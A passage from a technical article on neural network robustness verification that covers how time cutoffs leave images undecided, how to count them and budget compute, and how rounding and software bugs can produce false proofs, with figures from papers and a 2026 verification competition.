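The search does leave a range for the image's worst-case margin. Bunel and colleagues track the lowest bound among the open cases and the lowest margin found on any actual input, and the true value lies between them. But this range may not show how close the search was to finishing. The two-neuron example with $c = 2.5$ took five nodes, and after four of them the remaining case still had a bound of −0.5, the same as at the start.

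An incomplete verifier with a tighter relaxation may prove the same image robust without any search. Take 20 copies of the two-neuron network, and let the margin be 49 minus the sum of their outputs. The true worst-case margin is 9. The semidefinite relaxation bounds each copy's output above by 2.41, so its lower bound on the margin is about 0.7, which is positive and therefore proves robustness. The triangle relaxation bounds each output above by 3, which gives a lower bound of −11 on the margin. A search based on the triangle relaxation has to settle 12 of the copies, which takes more than a million nodes.

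Something similar probably happened on the MNIST network with one layer of 500 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on 1,645 images, including the 372 that only Raghunathan and colleagues' incomplete verifier proved robust. Training had optimized the network for the incomplete verifier's semidefinite bound. The exact verifier used linear programs, which the training did nothing to tighten, and it processed at most 29,887 nodes on any one image.

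Counting those 372 proofs leaves 1,273 images undecided and a range of 72.91–85.64% for adversarial accuracy.

### Six networks with a 1,000-second cutoff

Undecided images can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, proposed by Konstantin Kaulen. It uses three pairs of networks trained with MTL-IBP, each consisting of a standard convolutional network and a wider version. Kaulen ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds.

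The last two columns follow from the published figures by arithmetic.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided images | Range for adversarial accuracy | Time on undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 658 | 66.04–72.62% | 183 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 1,433 | 60.28–74.61% | 398 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 134 | 35.49–36.83% | 37 hours |
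| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 132 | 34.60–35.92% | 37 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 236 | 27.81–30.17% | 66 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 401 | 28.35–32.36% | 111 hours |

An upper end would be too high if the network had misclassified any of the undecided images before perturbation, but a verifier should settle such images at once.

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these totals don't establish which network in any pair is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.8 percentage points higher, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images. If the same share of undecided images were robust on both networks, the wide one would be more robust overall if that share exceeded 74%. The shares for Cbc and GLPK were 85% and 77% on a much smaller MNIST network, which is weak evidence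 here but makes a share above 74% plausible.

The other two comparisons are less uncertain. At ε = 8/255, the wide network can be more robust only if its 132 undecided images include at least 90 more robust ones than the standard network's 134. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network would need at least 55 more robust images among its 236 undecided ones than the wide network has among its 401. Both are possible, but the standard network is probably more robust in the first case and the wide network in the second.

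In total, αβ-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided, finding neither a proof nor a counterexample. At 1,000 seconds each, these images took about 832 hours of verifier time, or almost five weeks on one machine.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network according to how long αβ-CROWN had taken to decide them. Two had taken up to 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, and three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, while three were undecided. The table shows how the leading tools did on the resulting 60 images.

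| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The competition rules limit the sum of all cutoffs in a benchmark to six hours, so the average cutoff here was at most 360 seconds per image. αβ-CROWN had settled 42 of these images in the original run, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The totals don't show whether any of the 38 images it settled in the competition were among the 18 it had left undecided in the original run.

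SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the two best tools but proved nothing, so their advantage over it came from finding proofs. The 63% that αβ-CROWN settled is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary test images, because 30% of the selected images had been undecided, compared with 5% of the full set.

### Why longer cutoffs settle fewer and fewer images

A small share of the images usually takes most of the search. For example, Tjeng and colleagues settled every image for the adversarially trained MNIST network with two layers of 200 neurons. The solver needed at most one node for 90% of the images and at most three for 95%, but 103,481 for the hardest. The hardest 5% of the images took about 99% of all the nodes, and a single image took 12%.

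Running times with this pattern, where most are short but a few are so long that they dominate the total, are called heavy-tailed. A time limit hides how long the longest runs would have taken. On the network with 500 neurons, the 90th percentile was 17,608 nodes and the maximum was 29,887, less than twice as many. The solver stopped after 1,200 seconds, which kept the maximum low. Without a limit, the maximum could have been far higher.

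Branch and bound tends to produce heavy-tailed running times because the number of cases can grow exponentially. In the example with many copies of the two-neuron network, tripling the time limit settles only one more copy.

To see how much computing time a longer cutoff can take, suppose a verifier with a 10-second cutoff leaves 2,000 of 10,000 test images undecided, and each tenfold increase in the cutoff halves the number undecided.

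| Change in cutoff | Additional images settled | Additional time | Time per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 s | 1,000 | 25–50 hours | 1.5–3 minutes |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 500 | 125–250 hours | 15–30 minutes |
| 1,000 to 10,000 s | 250 | 625–1,250 hours | 2.5–5 hours |

The times are ranges because they depend on how soon the verifier decides the additional images. Images that stay undecided use the full extra time. For Kaulen's six networks, raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds could add up to 7,485 hours, or 312 days on one machine.

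A solved-against-time curve plots the number of images settled against the time allowed for each, showing how quickly the benefit of extra time shrinks. These curves are usually called cactus plots, and Ladner and colleagues include them for the competition. One run with a long cutoff gives the result for every shorter cutoff, as long as the verifier doesn't change its strategy to suit the time available.

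A plot of verification results against time shows accuracy only if proofs and counterexamples have separate curves. The share of images proved robust by time $t$ is the certified accuracy for a cutoff of $t$, which is a lower bound on the exact adversarial accuracy. The upper bound is 100% minus the share of images with counterexamples found by then. As $t$ grows, the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall.

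If solving times are heavy-tailed, a verifier whose curve is almost flat at the cutoff may keep settling a few more images for as long as it runs. The curve also doesn't show which images each verifier settled. On the network with 500 neurons, for example, the exact verifier's curve would not show the 372 images that only the incomplete verifier had proved robust.

### Four ways to count undecided images

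Researchers can count undecided images as not robust, count them as robust, leave them out, or report the range between the first two results. The table applies each treatment to the GLPK results, where the exact answer is known, and to Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255.

| Treatment of undecided images | MNIST with GLPK (exact value 95.62%) | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
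| Count as not robust | 92.70% | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Count as robust | 96.50% | 72.62% | 74.61% |
| Exclude | 96.36% | 70.69% | 70.36% |
| Report the range | 92.70–96.50% | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard network has a much higher reported accuracy than the wide one if undecided images count as not robust. The wide network has the higher accuracy if they count as robust, and the two look almost equal if they are left out. Every row uses the same proofs and counterexamples.

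If images left undecided at the time limit count as not robust, the result is certified accuracy. This favours networks that are easy to verify, because a robust image without a proof lowers the result as much as a vulnerable one. If undecided images count as robust, the result is the upper bound, which favours networks that are hard to verify and would be 100% if the verifier stopped immediately on every image.

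Excluding them replaces the full test set with the images that the verifier settled:

$$\text{rate after exclusion} = \frac{P}{P + C}.$$

The robust rate among settled images always lies between the two bounds, but it can be higher or lower than the adversarial accuracy. It equals the adversarial accuracy only if the undecided images are robust in the same proportion. In the GLPK results, 96.4% of the settled images were robust but only 77% of the undecided ones, so excluding the undecided images overstated the accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

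The error can be much larger. Suppose 60 of 100 images are robust. A verifier that finds proofs quickly and counterexamples slowly might prove 55 images robust and find counterexamples for 15. Excluding the 30 that time out gives 55 out of 70, or 79%. A different verifier, with a strong attack but a slow proof search, might find 38 counterexamples and only 20 proofs, which gives 20 out of 58, or 34%. Counting the timeouts first as non-robust and then as robust gives ranges of 55–85% for the first verifier and 20–62% for the second, and both contain the true value of 60%. An incomplete verifier without an attack never finds a counterexample, so after exclusion its rate is 100% if it proves even one image robust.

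Exclusion may also have affected some of the rates in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). The paper looks for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. One experiment finds a circuit for each of 100 batches of inputs per dataset and measures how many circuits stay close to the full network's output throughout a perturbation set. For circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs, the reported rates include 46.5% on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% on TaxiNet.

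If each batch counts once, no whole number of batches out of 100 gives 46.5% or 9.5%, but 46 out of 99 gives the first and 9 out of 95 gives the second. This suggests that the rates exclude a few batches, perhaps because the verifier did not settle them. If five TaxiNet batches are missing, the rate over all 100 is between 9% and 14%. That would not change the main comparison, because Hadad and colleagues report 100% for circuits chosen with the verifier.

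Undecided checks have a different effect on the circuits chosen with the verifier. The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the smaller circuit passes the check. If an undecided check counts as a failure, the component stays. A shorter time limit may then make the circuits larger, but not less robust.

### What a cutoff does to average times

The mean verification time depends on the cutoff whenever some images are undecided. For the network with 500 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues report a mean of 312 seconds. The 1,645 undecided images used at least 1,200 seconds each, which accounts for 197 of the 312 seconds. The settled images averaged at most 138 seconds. With a cutoff of 2,400 seconds, the mean would have risen to about 510 seconds if the verifier had settled no more images.

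The effect can be even stronger for a fast verifier. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of branch-and-bound methods, β-CROWN with the FSB branching rule averaged 118 seconds per check and reached the one-hour cutoff on 3 of 100 checks. If those three count as an hour each, they contribute 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 checks took about 10 seconds each on average.

If undecided images are counted as taking exactly the time limit, the mean verification time is lower than the true mean, because those images would have taken longer. Leaving them out lowers the mean further and makes a verifier look faster when it fails on difficult images.

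Penalized averages count each undecided image as a multiple of the cutoff. If the cutoff is $T$ and the verifier leaves $N_U$ of $N$ images undecided, then

$$\mathrm{PAR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{settled}} t_i + k\,T\,N_U\right),$$

where $t_i$ is the time for image $i$. PAR2 uses $k = 2$, so an undecided image with a cutoff of 1,200 seconds counts as 2,400. For the network with 500 neurons, PAR2 is about 510 seconds.

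The penalty can change which of two verifiers looks faster. Suppose verifier A settles 90 of 100 images in 10 seconds each but would need hours for the rest, and verifier B settles every image in 25 seconds.

| Average | Cutoff | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled images only | 100 s | 10 s | 25 s |
| Undecided images counted at the cutoff | 100 s | 19 s | 25 s |
| PAR2 | 100 s | 29 s | 25 s |
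| PAR2 | 50 s | 19 s | 25 s |

PAR2 is a score that combines speed with the number of images settled. With a cutoff of 100 seconds, it puts B ahead because it gives more weight to the ten images that A can't settle. With a cutoff of 50 seconds, A is ahead again, although neither verifier has changed. PAR2 doesn't estimate how long the undecided images would take.

The median time does not depend on the cutoff as long as the verifier settles more than half of the images before it. On the network with 500 neurons, the median was 39 nodes, and a longer cutoff would not change it. But the median does not reflect how long the hardest images take, and those account for most of the total time.

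## How should a fixed compute budget be divided?

The usual approach is to run the quickest methods on every test input and save exact search for the inputs they leave undecided. A plain test and an attack come first, followed by a fast incomplete verifier. An exact verifier then searches the remaining inputs until it reaches its cutoff.

An attack can only show that an input is not robust, and an incomplete verifier can only prove that an input is robust, so running them in either order leaves the same inputs for the exact verifier.

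Exact verifiers divide their work in a similar way. De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers typically use fast propagation to compute the ranges of hidden neurons and keep slower relaxations for the final margin. A network has thousands of hidden neurons but only a few margins, so the slower method runs far less often.

### An invented budget for 1,000 inputs

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. An attack takes 0.5 seconds per input and finds counterexamples for 250 of those 900. A fast bound takes one second per input and proves 500 of the remaining 650 robust, which leaves 150 for exact search.

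With a cutoff of 100 seconds, the exact verifier settles 75 of these in an average of 25 seconds each. The other 75 use the full 100 seconds:

$$75 \times 25 + 75 \times 100 = 9{,}375 \text{ s} \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}.$$

With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, it settles 90 in an average of 60 seconds each, and 60 inputs use the full time:

$$90 \times 60 + 60 \times 1{,}000 = 65{,}400 \text{ s} \approx 18.2 \text{ hours}.$$

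| Stage | Inputs tried | Inputs settled | Total time | Time per settled input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 900 | 250 | 7.5 minutes | 1.8 s |
| Fast bound | 650 | 500 | 10.8 minutes | 1.3 s |
| Exact search, first 100 s | 150 | 75 | 2.6 hours | 125 s |
| Exact search, 100 to 1,000 s | 75 | 15 | 15.6 hours | 62 minutes |

The longer cutoff adds about an hour of computation for each of the 15 additional inputs it settles, 30 times the time per decision in the first 100 seconds. The 60 inputs that stay undecided take up 96% of this extra time, while the 15 that are settled need only about four minutes each.

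These totals hold only if the verifier can resume a stopped search. If it has to start again, it repeats the first 100 seconds of work on each of the 75 unsettled inputs, which adds 2.1 hours. Raising the cutoff in large steps limits this repeated work. With tenfold steps, the earlier attempts add only about 11% to the time spent on an input that stays undecided.

Some budgets must cover the worst case. The six-hour limit in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe applies to the sum of all cutoffs, not to the time a verifier actually uses. Under that rule, the search on 150 inputs with a 1,000-second cutoff for each would need a budget of 41.7 hours, although it takes only 18.2.

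### Longer searches or more inputs?

In the example, the 75 undecided inputs leave a verification gap of 7.5 percentage points, and the longer cutoff narrows it to 6. But the 1,000 inputs are also only a sample. If the aim is to estimate adversarial accuracy on all inputs of the same kind, a different random sample would give a somewhat different result. For a measured share $p$ of $N$ inputs, the usual 95% sampling error is

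$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

or about 3 percentage points when $N$ is 1,000 and $p$ is near 60%.

The 15.6 hours could instead be used for more inputs. With the 100-second cutoff, the whole sequence takes an average of 10.5 seconds per test input, so the same time would cover about 5,300 more. The table is based on the assumptions that four fifths of the exact verifier's decisions are proofs and that the new inputs behave like the original ones.

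| Choice | Inputs | Range on the tested inputs | Range with sampling error | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s cutoff | 1,000 | 56.0–63.5% | 52.9–66.5% | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 s cutoff | 1,000 | 57.2–63.2% | 54.1–66.2% | 12.1 points |
| 100 s cutoff, more inputs | 6,300 | 56.0–63.5% | 54.8–64.7% | 9.9 points |

Testing more inputs narrows the range by 3.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the longer search. Testing more inputs helps more, even though the verification gap is wider than the range due to sampling error, because the longer search settles very few inputs per hour of computing.

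Additional inputs help less as the sample grows, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many inputs. In this example, the longer search becomes the better choice once the sample has about 5,900 inputs. The evaluation of Kaulen's wide CIFAR-10 network from the previous section is well past that point. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about 1 point in either direction, but the verification gap is 14.3 points, so more images would hardly help.

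Sampling error doesn't matter if the question is only about one fixed test set. It also matters less when comparing two networks on the same inputs, since an unusually difficult sample tends to lower both results.

### When does an extra stage save time?

Suppose a stage takes $c$ seconds per input and settles a share $s$ of the inputs it receives. If later stages would have spent an average of $d$ seconds on each input it settles, the stage saves time when

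$$s\,d > c.$$

The fast bound in the example takes one second per input and settles 77% of the inputs it receives, so it saves time if the exact verifier would need more than 1.3 seconds for each settled input. If it settled only 0.5%, that threshold would be 200 seconds. A separate bounding stage saves no time if the exact verifier begins by computing the same bound.

Whichever settles more inputs per second, the attack or the fast bound, should run first. In the example, both orders take 1,100 seconds. If the attack had found fewer counterexamples, running the bound first would have been faster. An attack can be worth running even if it saves no time, because its counterexamples give the upper bound on adversarial accuracy.

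Maleki and Adibi test a sequence of incomplete verifiers in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Each image goes to the fastest verifier first and moves to a slower one only if it still has no proof. A proof from any of them is enough, so the cascade certifies at least as many images as its best member. If verifier $j$ takes an average time $T_j$, and $R_j$ of the $N$ images still have no proof after it, the total time is

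$$N\,T_1 + R_1 T_2 + R_2 T_3 + \cdots$$

The experiments use a cascade of a linear-program bound followed by a semidefinite verifier. Both MNIST networks have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, but one was trained with a semidefinite method and the other with a linear-program bound. A stepwise version of the cascade starts with a semidefinite program that has few constraints and adds more only if it finds no proof. A faster version leaves out constraints that barely improve the bound. The table gives certified accuracy and average time per image at ε = 0.1.

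| Method | Semidefinite training | Time | Linear-program training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bound alone | 42% | not given | 82% | not given |
| Semidefinite verifier alone | 88% | 329 min | 88% | 329 min |
| Cascade | 88% | 191 min | 88% | 59 min |
| Stepwise cascade | 88% | 134 min | 88% | 42 min |
| Fast stepwise cascade | 88% | 111 min | 88% | 35 min |

The reported cascade times are 42% to 89.5% shorter than those of the semidefinite verifier alone, but they seem to be calculated rather than measured. On the first network, the linear-program bound left 58% of the images for the semidefinite verifier, and 58% of that verifier's 329 minutes is 191 minutes, the time reported for the cascade. The other cascade times fit the same calculation, which leaves out the time for the linear-program bound and assumes that the remaining images take as long as the average image.

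That assumption is doubtful for the stepwise cascade. On the first network, its loosest semidefinite program proves 42% of the images robust, the same share as the linear-program bound. If both methods prove the same images robust, the loosest program adds no proofs to the cascade, and the average time is about 188 minutes instead of 134.

Running the loosest program first takes more time than it saves. It takes 104 minutes per image and lets 42% of images skip a second program that takes 152 minutes, an average saving of only 64 minutes. The fast stepwise method, which runs both, takes 192 minutes per image, while the second program alone certifies the same 88% in 152. At ε = 0.25, the loosest program certifies no images, and the stepwise cascade is 13.5% slower than the full semidefinite verifier alone.

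Running an attack first could have saved more time. At ε = 0.25, PGD found counterexamples for 58% of the images on the first network, but the cascade still tried to prove them robust. By the same calculation, removing them first would have cut the average time from 134 to 44 minutes. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because Maleki and Adibi report that the verifier rejects many of these images early.

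The results for the second network are less certain. The semidefinite verifier's certified accuracy and running time are identical for both networks at all four values of ε, even though times are given to a hundredth of a minute. Such a match is unlikely for two different networks, so the baseline for the second may come from the first. The sample also seems small, because every published percentage is even, as it would be with 50 images. With 50 images, the sampling error on a result of 88% is about 9 points either way.

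A cascade can be a poor use of the budget even if it is much faster than its slowest member. The fastest cascade still took 35 minutes per image. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier averaged about five minutes on a semidefinite-trained network of the same size, although it left 16% of the images undecided.

### Stopping hopeless searches early

In the invented example, the 60 inputs that the exact search never settles use 60,000 of its 65,400 seconds. If a program could identify and abandon each of them after 50 seconds, the search would settle the same 90 inputs in 2.3 hours, less time than it takes to settle 75 with a 100-second cutoff.

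Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train classifiers to predict whether a verifier's search will reach its 600-second cutoff without an answer. The verifier pauses every ten seconds while a classifier estimates this probability. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the search stops and the input remains undecided. Stopping early can't produce a false proof, so certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound.

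The classifiers use information that the verifier already has, such as the initial bound, the lowest margin found by an attack, the number of open cases and the current lower bound. The last two were among the most useful for αβ-CROWN. The number of unstable neurons contributed little, perhaps because most searches ended long before splitting on all of them.

The table shows αβ-CROWN's combined results on 11 benchmarks with 7,519 checks. The last column gives the extra time per additional decision compared with the row above.

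| Stop if the predicted chance of a timeout exceeds | GPU time | Checks settled | Time per additional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 hours | 5,625 | |
| 90% | 49 hours | 5,744 | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 71 hours | 5,768 | 56 minutes |
| never stop early | 326 hours | 5,785 | 15 hours |

A threshold of 99% cut the time by 78% and lost 17 decisions, or 0.3%. Kaulen and colleagues report an average time saving of 64% at this threshold across benchmarks and three verifiers.

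Early stopping saved the most time where most of the searches would have timed out. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark called Marabou, where αβ-CROWN settled 193 of 500 checks, early stopping cut the time from 51.7 to 2.5 hours and lost one decision. On a small MNIST network where αβ-CROWN had settled 979 of 980 checks, it saved 16 minutes and lost ten decisions, because the classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from.

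These figures come from simulations on recorded runs and leave out the time needed to produce the training data. Kaulen and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of each benchmark's checks, all run until they finished or reached the full cutoff. A user who did this on a single test set could save time only on the other 20%, so a 95% saving would shrink to 19%. The method makes more sense for a user who expects to check many more inputs on the same network. Training on fewer checks would also take less time, but the predictions might be less accurate.

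The same information was less useful for predicting exactly how long a search would take. Kaulen and colleagues tried this after the first ten seconds, but the predictions didn't generalize well enough for practical use.

### Tuning and combining solvers

Mixed-integer solvers have many settings, such as how they choose the next split and how often they look for cutting planes. Automatic configuration tries different combinations on sample problems and keeps those that work best. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) applies this to verifiers based on mixed-integer programming. Each trial can take a long time, and settings that help on one input may slow the solver down on another.

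A portfolio uses several configurations instead of one. Suppose configuration A settles half the inputs in 10 seconds each and the rest in 1,000, while configuration B takes 1,000 seconds on the first half and 10 on the rest. Either one alone averages 505 seconds per input. Running both on every input and stopping when one finishes takes 20 seconds of processor time per input.

König, van Rijn and Hoos built such a portfolio for two verifiers, Venus and MIPVerify, which uses Tjeng and colleagues' encoding. It reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. Those are the best results, so a user's own network may benefit much less. Tuning also takes time, which is more likely to be worthwhile if the user will check many similar inputs.

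A portfolio can also combine different kinds of verifier. This can save time and settle more inputs, since each verifier may prove some that the others miss, as happened on Tjeng and colleagues' 500-neuron network.

A user who changes the cutoff may also need to change how the verifier divides its time. In Kaulen and colleagues' runs on two small fully connected networks, αβ-CROWN used a mixed-integer method for the first 40% of its time limit. That phase lasts 240 seconds with a 600-second cutoff but only 40 seconds with a 100-second cutoff.

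### When is exact search poor value?

Exact search adds little when certified accuracy is already close to attacked accuracy. In Maleki and Adibi's results for the network with linear-program training at ε = 0.1, the cascade certified 88% of the images and PGD found counterexamples for the other 12%, so no undecided images remained for an exact verifier to check.

Exact verification is also a poor use of compute if most of the remaining inputs would time out. On the Marabou benchmark, the 307 unsettled checks used about 51.2 of the 51.7 hours. A small trial can reveal this before the full run. If an exact verifier settles none of 20 randomly chosen undecided inputs, then with 95% confidence it would settle at most about 14% of all such inputs. For the 150 inputs in the invented example, that is at most 21 decisions, or 2.1 percentage points of the full test set. With a 1,000-second cutoff,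 the trial takes 5.6 hours, while the full search could take more than 40. If the trial goes badly, a tighter relaxation or another verifier is probably a better use of the time.

Each training update changes the network, so earlier proofs no longer apply. Even at 3.5 seconds per image, the average for the easiest network in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 58 hours, and training usually needs many passes. In their work on certified training, Kaulen and colleagues describe computing the exact worst-case loss as infeasible.

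A system that checks each new input during use may need an answer within a fraction of a second. Exact search can take milliseconds on one input and hours on the next, while a fast incomplete verifier has a much more predictable running time. With either method, the system needs a fallback for undecided inputs, such as asking a person to review them. The correct class is also unknown during use, so the verifier can prove only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. A longer search would not reveal whether that answer is correct.

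## Can a result reported as exact be wrong?

A result reported as exact can be wrong, because an exact verifier's guarantee assumes that the program has no mistakes and computes without rounding error. Nearly all verifiers round their numbers, and several well-known ones have contained mistakes. A false proof of robustness wrongly counts an image toward certified accuracy, which may then no longer be a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. A false counterexample can make the upper bound too low.

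### Rounding near the decision boundary

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, a common format on graphics processors, keeps about seven decimal digits. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near a score of 7.1 are about 0.0000005 apart. Rounding happens after almost every multiplication and addition in a network, so the total error in a score can be larger than this gap.

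An error of this size won't change the result for an image whose worst-case margin is 0.4, but if the margin is 0.0000003, the computed value may be negative. Branch and bound is vulnerable to such errors because it discards a case as soon as the bound is above zero, however slightly, and wrongly discarding even one case among thousands invalidates the proof.

The order of additions also affects the result. Single precision can't store 2^24 + 1, or 16,777,217, and rounds it to 2^24. Therefore

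$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, both orders give 1.

Mixed-integer solvers add another source of error because they accept solutions that slightly violate a constraint. In Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, each unstable neuron has a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and its output satisfies $h \le u\,a$. If the solver accepts any $a$ within 0.00001 of a whole number and $u$ is 1,000, it can treat the neuron as off and still give it an output of 0.01. This error could produce a false counterexample, which running the actual network would expose. Rounding can also produce a false proof by pushing a bound above zero or by making a case that contains a counterexample look empty.

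Incomplete verifiers have the same numerical problem, since they also compute their ranges and linear formulas in floating point. They can still report a false proof for some images, even though they leave some robust images undecided.

### Does the proof cover the network that runs?

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Verifiers analyze a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at each step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. Deployed programs often divide a sum among parallel processors, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Because rounding errors depend on that order, the same image may receive slightly different scores on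 the same machine.

A more precise verifier doesn't solve this problem. In the sum above, a verifier working in double precision correctly computes 1, but a network that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0.

Some verifiers use safe rounding, which rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. For the same sum in single precision, adding from left to right gives the range

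$$[2^{24},\, 2^{24}+2] - 2^{24} = [0,\, 2],$$

which contains both possible results. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets the range [1, 1], which misses the 0 that the deployed network may compute. Safe rounding always covers the real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that it also covers the deployed result if the verifier knows which orders of operations give the lowest and highest values. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary unpredictably, and they demonstrate that numerical differences can mislead every verifier they tested.

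The deployed network can also be more robust than the real-number one, because it accepts fewer inputs. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. With ε = 2/255, an adversary can choose among at most five levels for each value, whereas the real-number perturbation set also includes all the values between them. An exact verifier may therefore find a counterexample that no such file can store.

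A developer who can limit the rounding error can allow for it in the proof. Suppose each deployed score differs from its real-number value by at most τ throughout the perturbation set. The margin is the difference between two scores, so

$$m_{\text{deployed}}(x') \ge m(x') - 2\tau.$$

A proof that the real-number margin always exceeds 2τ covers the deployed network. Comparing the two networks' scores on sample images can suggest a value for τ but can't prove it. Szász and colleagues show that the real-number and deployed networks can differ arbitrarily, so it isn't safe to assume τ is small for a network from an untrusted source.

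### Programming errors and hidden counterexamples

A programming error can produce a false proof even when the margin is far from zero and the arithmetic is exact. Such errors are hard to detect on ordinary test images. If one verifier reports a proof and no other program finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or a counterexample may exist that none of the programs found.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training networks to have known counterexamples. They generated random inputs and labels, and for some inputs they chose a random altered copy near the edge of the perturbation set. They trained each network to misclassify these copies by a small margin, while also training it to classify other nearby inputs correctly. This adversarial training used the perturbations that an attack had found in the last 300 rounds.

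They then ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, to search for the planted counterexamples, and kept only the inputs on which every attack failed. This left 206 inputs across 26 small networks, and any proof of robustness for one of these inputs is false.

The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. Each verifier had 100 seconds per input.

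| Verifier | False proofs | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| αβ-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the false proofs from αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different amount, so the bounds were for the wrong calculation. The library's developers corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two tools' results could easily have missed the error, since both used the faulty code.

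Marabou's false proofs involved one network with a smooth activation function and two vision transformers, a more complex kind of image classifier. The developers suspected a problem in how Marabou used the solver Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

The counts of zero false proofs for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are weaker evidence than they look. Neither tool supported the vision transformers, which accounts for the 20 missing inputs. Zhou and colleagues also tested inputs without planted counterexamples, and neither tool proved any of those robust on the average-pooling networks. The lack of false proofs on those networks may therefore only reflect a failure to prove anything.

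To test how well the benchmark detects errors, Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the perturbation set and the ranges of the hidden neurons by a chosen percentage. On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only after they had shrunk the ranges by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool, so a version that made every range 20% too narrow would have passed.

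The planted counterexamples lie in the outer 2% of the perturbation set, so shrinking the set even slightly excludes them from the search. The broken verifiers probably went undetected because their bounds were still too loose to complete a proof in the time allowed. When Zhou and colleagues made the tools skip new branch-and-bound cases at random, no false proof appeared until the tools skipped 38% to 45% of them.

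### Errors in the 2026 competition

Earlier editions of the annual competition accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the perturbation set, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For instance, a network might be robust at ε = 0.1 but have a counterexample in which one pixel moves by 0.10001.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the perturbation set. They ran the networks with one fixed version of the software and checked the outputs. If an output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, they put the counterexample in a separate class. The tool that submitted it received credit, but the organisers didn't use it to overturn another tool's proof.

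This rule reduces disputes over rounding but doesn't eliminate them. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference run also uses floating point, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another.

They also counted each tool's "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The table covers the competition's main set of benchmarks.

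| Tool | Errors | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 0 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 998 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 695 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | 1,007 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 | 7 on shifted digits, 3 on aircraft networks |
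| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | 355 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | 898 | SAT ReLU |
| αβ-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | SoundnessBench |

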